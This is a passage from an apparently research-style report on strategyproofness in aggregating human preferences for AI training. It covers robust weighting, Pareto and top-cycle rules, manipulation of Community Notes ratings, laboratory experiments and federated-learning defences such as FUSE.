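Randomization can reduce the loss. One rule rotates the coordinate axes by a random angle before taking the medians, which lowers the ratio at p = 1 to 4/π. Another chooses the average of everyone's reported locations half the time and a randomly drawn person's reported location otherwise. This second rule is strategyproof because the expected loss from misreporting is at least as large as the expected gain. If one of n people misreports by a distance x, the average moves at most x/n closer to them, and the rule uses the average only half the time, so their expected gain is at most x/(2n). But the rule also draws that person's report with probability 1/(2n), which puts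 the facility a distance x from where they want it, for an expected loss of x/(2n).

The table shows the guaranteed ratios, with the last column assuming a large number of people.

| p | Largest weight for one of 100 people | Line, best deterministic rule | Plane, best deterministic rule | Plane, better of the two randomised rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
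| 4 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| ∞ | 1 | 2 | 2 | Just under 2 |

The figure of 1.55 also holds on a line, which is surprising. Feigenbaum and colleagues had earlier shown that for whole-number values of p above 2, randomising between people's locations, medians and the best location can't improve on the median's guarantee when there are many people. The rule behind the 1.55, which Feldman and Wilf had introduced for the line, avoids this limit because it uses the plain average, which isn't generally the best location when p is above 2.

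Chan and colleagues also prove that, for any symmetric monotone norm of people's distances from the outcome, choosing the median of each coordinate gives at most twice the minimum value. Such norms treat everyone alike and never fall when somebody's distance grows. The worst-case weighted distance over any set of weights that treats everyone alike is one of these norms. An example is the average distance of the furthest few people. In this setting, truthfulness at most doubles the worst-case distance, however uncertain the designer is about the weights. The guarantee doesn't cover a designer who thinks that, say, patients deserve between 20% and 60% of the weight and everyone else shares the rest.

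It also assumes that all labelers mind a given distance equally. When their stakes can differ without limit, the 1/k bound shows that every strategyproof rule can lose nearly all the available welfare even under averaging, so uncertainty about the weights adds little further loss.

### Ruling out options instead of scoring them

Preparing for the worst weighting is only one form of robustness. A more cautious designer could say that option a beats option b only if a scores at least as high as b under every weighting in the set and higher under at least one. The designer would then keep every option that no other option beats, so the result is a set of options rather than a single winner.

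Under this approach, widening the weight set makes it harder to manipulate the outcome by exaggerating. Suppose labeler 1 gains 0.2 from b relative to a, labeler 2 loses 0.2, and the designer thinks labeler 1's weight should be between 40% and 60%. Some of these weightings favour a and others favour b, so both options stay. If labeler 1 reports 0 for a and 1 for b, even the 40% weighting favours b, by 0.4 to 0.12, and a drops out. But if the set contains every weighting, it includes one that gives labeler 1 no weight. That weighting still favours a, so labeler 1 can't remove a by exaggerating.

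If the set contains every possible weighting, option a beats option b only if at least one labeler prefers a and none prefers b. Options that no other option beats are called Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto rule returns all of them. Like the question-by-question voting in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, this rule uses only which option each labeler prefers, not how strongly.

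Whether the Pareto rule is strategyproof depends on when a labeler prefers one set to another. In 1977 the economist Jerry Kelly proposed a very cautious comparison, in which a new set is better only if everything in it is at least as good as everything in the old one, and something in it is strictly better than something in the old one. Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, interprets this as complete ignorance of how someone will pick the final option from the set. A less cautious comparison, attributed to Peter Fishburn, ignores the options that both sets share in some cases. It requires the options a lie adds to be better than everything in the old set, and everything in the new set to be better than the options the lie removes. According to Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, this suits a labeler who expects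 a chairperson with unknown tastes to make the final choice.

The Pareto rule is strategyproof under both comparisons when labelers are never indifferent between options. An honest labeler's favourite always survives, so a lie cannot add an option they like better than everything in the honest set. A lie could only help by removing options. To remove an option z, the labeler must falsely rank above it some option x that everyone else prefers to z. The labeler must truly consider x worse than z, because z survives when they are honest. After the lie, either x or an option that beats it survives, so the labeler has removed z while keeping an option they like less.

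Indifference weakens this protection. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer note in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) that the Pareto rule remains strategyproof under Kelly's comparison when people may be indifferent. Under Fishburn's comparison, no rule that treats labelers alike and returns only Pareto-optimal options remains strategyproof, including the Pareto rule. This result, by Brandt, Saile and Stricker, appears in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024). Indifference matters for language models because people often don't care which of two similar answers they get.

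### Sets too large to use

The Pareto rule is hard to manipulate by lying, largely because it leaves so much undecided. In the earlier example with outputs P to T, it removes only T, which nobody wants. It gives the designer no reason to choose S, which everyone finds acceptable, over the three labelers' favourites.

A theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz suggests that this is hard to avoid. Their version concerns voters who maximise expected utility. *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) shows that it is equivalent to a simpler version by Alan Taylor, in which optimists compare sets by their best option and pessimists by their worst. The theorem applies when there are at least three options and each can be the only winner for some combination of reports. If neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate such a rule, it has a weak dictator, someone whose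 first choice is always in the winning set. A rule that treats labelers alike must then make every labeler a weak dictator, so if a thousand labelers have a thousand different favourites, it must return all thousand.

Some rules are more decisive and still resist lying under Fishburn's weaker assumptions about what labelers want. One is the top cycle, which selects the smallest group of options in which every member beats every outsider by majority vote. In the example, majorities prefer S to each of the other outputs, so the top cycle contains only S. Brandt and Lederer prove that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only strategyproof rule that depends only on the margins between pairs of options and can select any possible set of options as winners. It might suit pooled comparisons, which record only these margins. But Brandt shows that once people can be indifferent between options,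 the top cycle can be manipulated even under Kelly's comparison.

A designer also has to pick one option from the set, and this can restore the incentive to lie. Suppose labeler 1 ranks three options b, a, c and labeler 2 ranks them c, a, b. All three are Pareto-optimal, and the designer picks the first in alphabetical order, which is a. If labeler 1 instead submits b, c, a, both labelers appear to prefer c to a. Only b and c remain, and the designer picks b, labeler 1's favourite. The lie is safe if labeler 1 knows the designer chooses alphabetically, but risky otherwise because c might win.

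No other fixed method of picking would solve this. The whole procedure, from reports to final choice, would still select a single winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to it. Every option can win, because the Pareto rule returns only that option when everyone ranks it first. With three or more options, only a dictatorship would therefore be strategyproof.

Drawing from the surviving options with equal chances doesn't prevent manipulation either. In the example, honesty would give labeler 1 an equal chance of a, b or c, while the lie would give an equal chance of b or c. If b is worth 1 and c is worth 0, labeler 1 gains by lying whenever a is worth less than 0.5. More generally, as *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* explains, rules that draw evenly from a set and never choose a Pareto-dominated option can be strategyproof only if one or two people control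 them.

Max-min and averaging can also be used to pick an option from a shortlist drawn up with the weight set. If a designer selects the shortlisted option with the highest robust score, people can again gain by lying about how strongly they feel.

### Labelers who do not know the weights

In all these cases the designer is uncertain about the right weights, but the labelers may know the training rule perfectly. A company could publish its weight set, and labelers could then work out which lies would benefit them. The company could also keep the set secret, or choose it after collecting the reports, which would leave the labelers uncertain too.

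Even when the weight set is public, nobody knows the effective weights in advance. Wang and colleagues, for instance, start from equal weights and use samples of the model's answers to adjust them in small steps until the weighting is as unfavourable as possible. But labelers can manipulate max-min training without knowing these weights, such as by shrinking all their reported utilities when the trainer doesn't rescale them.

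Social choice theorists use a similar test for lying under limited information. In *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) count a rule as manipulable if some voter can tell a lie that leaves them no worse off in every case they consider possible and better off in at least one. They compare voters who know nothing about the others with voters who know only which options would win if they voted honestly. Labelers who already use the current model might have something like the second kind of knowledge. For the Borda count and two other point-scoring rules, Berzi and colleagues found that whether manipulation is possible depends heavily on the numbers of voters and options.

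Some lies also pass this test when the labeler doesn't know the weight set. Suppose the trainer selects a single output and doesn't rescale the reports. If a labeler raises the report for their favourite output, the outcome can only change to that output. If they lower the report for their least-liked output, the outcome can only change away from it. This holds for every weight set because a higher reported utility never lowers an output's robust score. If everyone's reports already run from 0 to 1, these two lies are unavailable, and lies about the outputs in between can backfire.

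Keeping the rule secret is more useful against manipulation when the best lie depends on the rule. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) studied voters who know how everyone else will vote but not which of several voting rules will apply. With three candidates and seven voters, 29% of all possible elections under plurality voting contained at least one voter who could be sure to gain by lying. The figure fell to 9% when voters did not know whether the rule would be plurality or instant runoff, but instant runoff alone also gave 9%. With four voters, the Borda count alone gave 25% and a related elimination rule gave 15%, but when voters did not know which of the two applied, none could be sure to gain by lying.

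The effect can reverse if voters lie whenever doing so would help them under at least one possible rule and hurt them under none. Holliday and Pacuit found that with three candidates and seven voters, more elections allowed such a lie when voters were unsure whether the Borda count or instant runoff would be used than when they knew it would be either one.

The example with formal and casual answers shows why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose the cap on each group's weight is secret, reports can go up to 2, and the casual group is honest.

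| Formal group's report | Formal answers if the cap is below two-thirds | Formal answers if the cap is above two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (understated) | 0% | 67% |
| 1 (honest) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 (overstated) | 100% | 33% |

A group that prepares for the worst will be honest, because honesty guarantees 50%. A group that maximises its expected utility will almost always lie. It does better on average by overstating if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the cap is below two-thirds, and by understating if it thinks the chance is lower. It is indifferent between these lies and honesty only if it puts the chance at exactly 25%.

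### Deliberate ambiguity

Economists have studied how a designer could exploit such pessimism. Bose and Renou (2011), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, build ambiguity into a mechanism because people who dislike it will respond differently. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017) proved in *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* that a seller can profit by hiding features of the sale from a buyer who dislikes ambiguity. In both papers the participants think about the worst case, whereas under a robust objective the designer does.

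If everyone judges their prospects by the worst case, the conflict between honesty and efficiency can disappear. In *Uncertainty, efficiency and incentive compatibility*, De Castro and Yannelis prove that in their model of an economy, every efficient allocation gives people a reason to be truthful if and only if everyone judges their prospects this way. A designer therefore can't rely on this result unless everyone is this pessimistic.

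Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, gives an example that shows how fragile the incentive can be. Three bidders offer 9, 6 and 1 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The first bidder wins and should pay 6, but the auctioneer isn't allowed to keep the money. The auctioneer therefore announces two payment rules and selects one after the bidding, by a procedure that does not depend on the bids:

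| | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original auction | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule A | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bidder's worst case is the same as in the original auction, so bidders who consider only the worst case still have no reason to lie. But suppose the second bidder lies by raising their bid from 6 to 8. Their rebate rises from 3 to 4 under rule A and doesn't change under rule B, which is their worst case. A bidder who considers rule A at all will therefore prefer to lie, at least if they know that the first bidder has offered 9.

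Odahara's method also works only while people don't know how often each rule applies, so it suits one-off decisions better than stable, repeated ones, where people can learn the frequencies. If a company retrained its model every few months with the same secret set of weights, the models' behaviour would gradually reveal that set.

A small amount of ignorance might be enough to make a nearly truthful rule exactly truthful. *Approximate Bayesian Implementation and Exact Maxmin Implementation* (Song, 2019) proves that a form of approximate truthfulness for people with ordinary beliefs is equivalent to exact truthfulness for people who face slight ambiguity and prepare for the worst. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to training from comparisons, and it would still require people to prepare for the worst.

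### Weight sets built from people's claims

A designer who is unsure about the weights may ask the people affected. This gives them another way to manipulate the model, even though it seems fair. If the weight set includes every weighting that somebody proposes, anyone can add one that puts all the weight on themselves.

In the thirty-labeler version of the P-to-T example, one labeler who reported 1 for P and 0 for everything else could not change the outcome under equal weights, because S still won by 0.58 to 0.50. Suppose this labeler also proposes a weighting that counts only their own utility. The robust score of S then falls to 0 while P's stays at 0.50, so P wins. If all thirty labelers propose weightings that count only their own utility, the objective becomes max-min, even though the designer started with equal weights.

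Asking each group for the smallest weight it would accept is no safer. With the two rival groups, suppose the formal group demands a minimum and the designer allows any weighting that meets it. A minimum of up to one-half changes nothing if both groups report their utilities honestly, but anything above one-half makes every answer formal. If both groups demand more than half, no weighting satisfies them, and the designer has to lower at least one group's minimum. Groups that expect this will ask for more than they want, much as a group may overstate its size when size determines its weight.

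Even if the designer asked people only about each other's weights, people could increase their own by claiming that their rivals deserve little, because the weights have to add up to one.

A cap on each person's weight that no claim can raise works better, because it still limits each person's influence. In the example with thirty labelers, suppose people may propose any weighting that gives nobody more than a tenth of the total weight. The lie can lower the score of S only from 0.60 to 0.54, however the liar distributes the remaining weight, and S still beats P.

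## Whether people misreport in practice, and whether a trainer could tell

A cap on each person's weight limits what someone can gain by lying, but it also limits how much a trainer can help someone who really is badly off. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often people misreport and whether a trainer could tell. People misreport in experiments, and probably on rating platforms too, when they can see that it benefits them. No published study seems to have documented labelers, or participants in a public consultation, misreporting to change a deployed language model.

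### Dividing a budget in the laboratory

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) compared two voting rules in an experiment with 120 people, mostly students. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. The researchers assigned each person an ideal division and paid more the closer the group's result came to it, so they knew which votes were false. Half the groups used the average of the five proposals, and the other half took the median amount proposed for each project and scaled the three medians to add up to 100.

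| | Average | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that matched the voter's true ideal | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Results that honest voting would have produced | 0% | 13.5% |
| Average payoff per round | 33.3 | 39.3 |

When votes were averaged, people quickly learned to exaggerate. In the rounds where they knew only their own ideal, 21% of votes were honest at first and 2% by the fifth round. They learned this from the result and their own payoff, without ever seeing how the others had voted. Over a third of all votes matched the predicted equilibrium, in which nearly everyone puts all the money on one project. Fewer people found the best lie when it was less obvious. In one set of preferences, the equilibrium required two of the five voters to back a project other than the one they most wanted to fund, and only 11% of votes matched it.

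Voters can also gain by lying under the scaled median, but the useful lies are harder to find. One voter's ideal was 20, 20 and 60, and honest voting would have produced 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By proposing 35, 35 and 30, that voter could have lowered the median for the third project from 60 to 30 while the other two medians stayed at 10. Scaling 10, 10 and 30 up to a total of 100 gives 20, 20 and 60, the voter's ideal. Nobody in this position found the lie, even in the rounds where they knew everyone's ideal.

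Even so, four-fifths of the votes under the median rule were false. About half of these false votes would not have left the voter worse off if the others had been honest, since someone above the median can usually report a different figure above it without changing the result. Some participants said afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others. People whose vote was decisive were honest 30% of the time, compared with 16% for everyone else. So removing the reward for lying doesn't necessarily produce honest reports, and a trainer who also used those reports to measure welfare could get a badly wrong answer.

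Lying is unusually rewarding in small groups. If one of five voters moves 100 units from one project to another, the average shifts by 20 units, whereas one of 5,000 labelers doing the same would shift it by 0.02. The experiment also had no max-min rule, so it doesn't show whether people would learn to understate their satisfaction as quickly as they learned to exaggerate.

### Ratings that need support from both sides

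Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, applies a rule that requires agreement across groups to millions of real ratings. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the system as a model that predicts each rating:

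predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X shows a note publicly only if its estimated quality exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40. When only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for that support and the quality estimate stays low. A dissatisfied side can therefore block something the other side wants, as under max-min training. The system also infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so raters can influence how it classifies them.

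Some users have organised to exploit this. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five coordinated accounts that were active during the 2024 British election. They gave poor ratings to 97% of the corrective notes on the tweets they were protecting, and an unusually large share of visible notes disappeared from 84 tweets by Conservative politicians and related accounts. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a Telegram channel asked its 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note lost its public status about a day later, and the reporters found at least twenty similar requests from that channel and one other.

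The two cases show that people will coordinate their ratings to change a result, and that followers can take part without understanding the algorithm. Neither case proves that anyone misreported. A loyal party supporter may sincerely find corrections of the party unhelpful, and the note on the Telegram channel's post might have lost its status anyway as more ratings came in.

Simulations suggest that a small group of raters could manipulate which notes pass. Using X's data, Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold, if the accounts appeared to hold different views. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that a minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress targeted helpful notes. The first estimate covers only the core model, not X's other defences, such as looking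 for accounts that rate alike. X added more defences after this research. A few ratings also matter more here than in training a language model, because each note has a separate vote, with about 69 ratings on average.

The best evidence that ordinary raters change their answers comes from a rule change at Community Notes. In September 2022 it began scoring raters by how often they agreed with the eventual verdict on a note, and it required new users to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters with the minority viewpoint fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

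This looks like people hiding minority opinions to keep their standing, but there was no comparison group exempt from the new rule. The posts people were rating may have changed because Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Following the same 1,202 people rules out new users as the cause, but not new topics. If people were hiding their opinions, they moved towards the majority, which is the opposite of feigning dissatisfaction. How people misreport depends on what the rule rewards, and this rule rewarded agreement.

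### People who know they are training an AI

People may try to influence an AI system even when it costs them money. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to offers to split $10. Someone who accepted an offer got the proposed share, while a rejection left both sides with nothing. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. These participants were more likely than the others to reject offers of $3 or less. In a second experiment, people behaved the same way even when only strangers would face the AI.

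Participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so turning down $3 cost them less than a cent on average. But a false answer to a comparison usually costs a labeler nothing. The second experiment also weakens the argument that paid labelers have no stake in a model they will never use. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI the habits they wanted it to have.

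Whether this counts as misreporting depends on what the trainer wants to learn. Participants who turned down $3 misrepresented how they would normally play for money, but they may have accurately shown how they wanted an AI to treat people. A trainer who asks labelers directly how a model should behave would have no reason to object to that.

Users have also deliberately corrupted deployed systems. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. They sabotaged Tay through what they said to it rather than by misreporting which of its answers they preferred.

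Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 comes closer to RLHF because users could rate its messages thumbs up or thumbs down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained an improved version using 94,428 of these reactions. They classed about 30% of the people who talked to the bot as adversarial or toxic, yet much of their feedback seemed genuine. The table shows how often independent judges rated the bot's messages as good.

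| | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that users liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Messages without feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |

In both kinds of conversation, the judges were more likely to approve of an answer if it had received a thumbs up, though the difference was smaller in adversarial conversations. People who try to provoke a chatbot don't necessarily lie about which answers they like.

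Most of the documented lies by paid workers were told for money. Hao and Duan cite research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where many workers falsely claimed to have the demographic traits, experience or devices that better-paid tasks required. Those workers wanted access to the tasks rather than influence over a model. But a trainer who gave extra weight to screen-reader users might also have to take people's word that they use one.

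### What a labeler would need to know

Labelers lack much of the information that made lying easy in these settings. The students saw the result of every vote within minutes and could adjust the next one. X publishes the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so anyone can work out how a rating affects a note. A labeler who compares two answers may never learn how the company combines the reports. The next version of the model will also differ for many reasons besides that labeler's reports, so the labeler would learn very little by trial and error.

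Some lies require less knowledge than others. People need only a rough idea of the rule to exaggerate under averaging or to feign indifference under max-min training without rescaling. A company might even reveal that it uses a max-min rule by announcing that it favours the worst-off, as a reason to trust its model. Lying about irrelevant options, as under the Borda count, requires a good idea of what others will report.

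Many people would not bother to lie when their report is one among thousands. The few who did would do little harm under averaging, but the same is true under max-min training only if the trainer puts each labeler in a large group.

Coalitions remove several of these obstacles. One organiser can study the rule and tell everyone else what to answer, as the Telegram channel did. The followers could then change a close result under averaging or make an entire group look badly off under max-min. A company can make this harder by recruiting labelers separately and choosing which comparisons each one sees. Community Notes, by contrast, lets users choose which notes to rate. A model that learns from public feedback has less protection because anyone with a large following can direct people to it.

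### When a high loss earns more weight

Researchers have more thoroughly studied whether a trainer can tell real hardship from feigned hardship in federated learning. In this setting, many devices or organisations train one shared model without handing over their data. Each participant, called a client, calculates how the model should change to fit its own data and sends that update to a central server. The server combines the updates, sends out the new model and repeats the process.

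Fair versions of this method give more influence to clients whose data the model handles badly. If F_i is client i's loss, a measure of the model's errors on that client's data, a common objective is to minimise

the average over clients of F_i^(q+1) / (q + 1)

When q is 0, this is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, minimising the objective comes closer to minimising the loss of the worst-off client. It gives the same model as minimising the L_p norm from facility location, with losses in place of distances and p equal to q + 1. Each client multiplies its update Δ_i by F_i^q before sending it, so with q = 1, a client with twice the loss gets twice the weight.

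This creates a problem for a server that receives only the finished product. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, express it as an identity that holds for every positive number λ:

(λF_i)^q × (λ^(−q) Δ_i) = F_i^q × Δ_i

With q = 1, a client with a loss of 4 and an update of size 1 sends the same message as a client with a loss of 1 and an update of size 4 in the same direction. The server therefore can't tell from a message's size whether the model performs poorly for a client or the client has inflated its update. Trusting large messages rewards inflation, but discarding them ignores the clients that the objective is meant to protect.

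Seeing each client's loss separately would not be enough for a trainer to detect misreporting. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared clients that had unusual data with clients whose data contained wrong labels. The two groups had similar losses, and in theory their losses can overlap completely. A hospital with rare cases has a high loss because the model hasn't learned to recognise them, while a hospital with wrong labels has a high loss because the model's correct answers count as errors.

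In tests on brain scans, a fair method gave extra weight to both kinds of client, and adding a filter against bad data reduced the weight of both. When some labels were wrong, fair methods could do worse than ordinary federated learning, which is not designed to be fair.

Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how clearly the model separates a client's images into clusters, which doesn't require the labels. When the loss is high, blurred clusters suggest that the data is unusual, while clear clusters suggest that the labels are wrong.

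### Checking updates against trusted examples

FUSE also relies on outside information. The server holds a small set of correctly labelled examples, 20 for each class, such as cats or trucks. It uses these to calculate how training on each class alone would change the model. An honest client's update should be roughly a mixture of these changes, because the method assumes that clients differ only in how much of each class they have. FUSE first rejects updates whose mixture is implausibly large compared with the median client's. It then uses any remaining rejections on the updates that fit a mixture least well.

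Sun, Liu and colleagues tested this with ten honest clients and four attackers in each round. They tried seven kinds of attack and recorded the model's accuracy under the most damaging one. The table also shows how often FUSE and a simpler filter based only on update size rejected honest updates from the 20% of clients with the highest losses.

| Data | Accuracy under the worst attack, FUSE | Same, best alternative | High-loss honest updates rejected, FUSE | Same, size filter |
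|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | **73.9%** | 43.8% | 0.2% | 35.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | **92.4%** | 88.5% | 1.7% | 35.7% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | **78.3%** | 61.2% | 0% | 24.0% |
| AG News (news articles) | **77.8%** | 64.4% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

A trainer can therefore both protect high-loss clients and resist attackers if it has a good reference to check updates against. The size filter, which lacks one, rejected between a fifth and a third of the high-loss honest updates, or slightly more, and still let through over 30% of the attackers' updates.

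The 9.7% for AG News is an average, and FUSE did much worse under one attack, rejecting 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the attackers. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, so a trainer who watched accuracy alone might not notice that FUSE had rejected most of the updates from the clients it was supposed to help.

Overestimating the number of attackers does similar harm. FUSE needs to know in advance how many updates it may reject. In a test on MNIST, the researchers kept this number at four while reducing the real number of attackers from four to zero. The model stayed about as accurate, but in the worst case the honest clients' share of the influence that fairness should have given them fell from 84% to 61%. A trainer who guards against liars without knowing how common they are may mostly penalise honest people.

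### Why preferences are harder to check

The attackers in these experiments want the shared model to fail, whereas a self-interested labeler wants it to work well but more in their favour, and has every reason to send a report that looks ordinary. In the closest test, attackers kept their updates within the range that honest clients could plausibly send. FUSE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.4% without an attack to 65.6%. Sun, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FUSE's two checks cannot identify an attacker whose update has a plausible size and mixture.

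A trainer also has no trusted reference for checking reported preferences. Everyone can agree that a photograph shows a truck, so a server can use twenty labelled photographs to learn something about what an honest client would send. But a group of trusted labelers would reveal only their own preferences, and someone who disagreed with all of them might still be sincere.

Comparisons alone can't show whether a labeler is misreporting, for a reason that resembles the FUSE identity. A labeler who answers as though they had a different reward function gives each answer with the same probability as an honest person who has it. With more comparisons, the trainer could estimate that reward function more precisely but still couldn't tell whether the labeler really had it.

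A trainer could instead look for people who disagree with everyone else. Xu and colleagues did this with BlenderBot's users, discarding feedback from anyone who disagreed too often with a model trained on the other users' reactions. This raised the accuracy of their reward model from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on just 22,928 judgments from paid workers raised it to 88.8%. The filter makes sense for judgments about whether a reply was nonsensical or off topic. But if people are judging how cautious or formal a model should be, it would remove honest minorities first, leaving max-min training without the groups it is meant to protect.

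A better check would use evidence of hardship that doesn't come from a labeler's answers, much as Wu and colleagues measured clusters without using labels. For example, someone whose device runs a screen reader probably has trouble with tables. But few of the preferences labelers express come with such evidence, and people could fake some of it once they knew it earned extra weight.

Trainers can also test the rule itself by having a program search for false reports that would benefit a labeler. Designers of automated auctions already run such searches during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that a search can miss the most beneficial false reports, which makes a rule look safer than it is. Searching also doesn't show whether labelers would misreport, only what they could gain by doing so.

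An experiment could measure misreporting directly. A company could randomly split its labelers into two sets, train one model under a max-min rule, for the worst-off half-and-half mixture of groups, and another with fixed weights, and truthfully tell each set which rule applied to them. If those under the max-min rule reported weaker preferences or less satisfaction, the difference would show how much the rule had changed their answers. The company would learn how common misreporting was, but not which labelers had done it.
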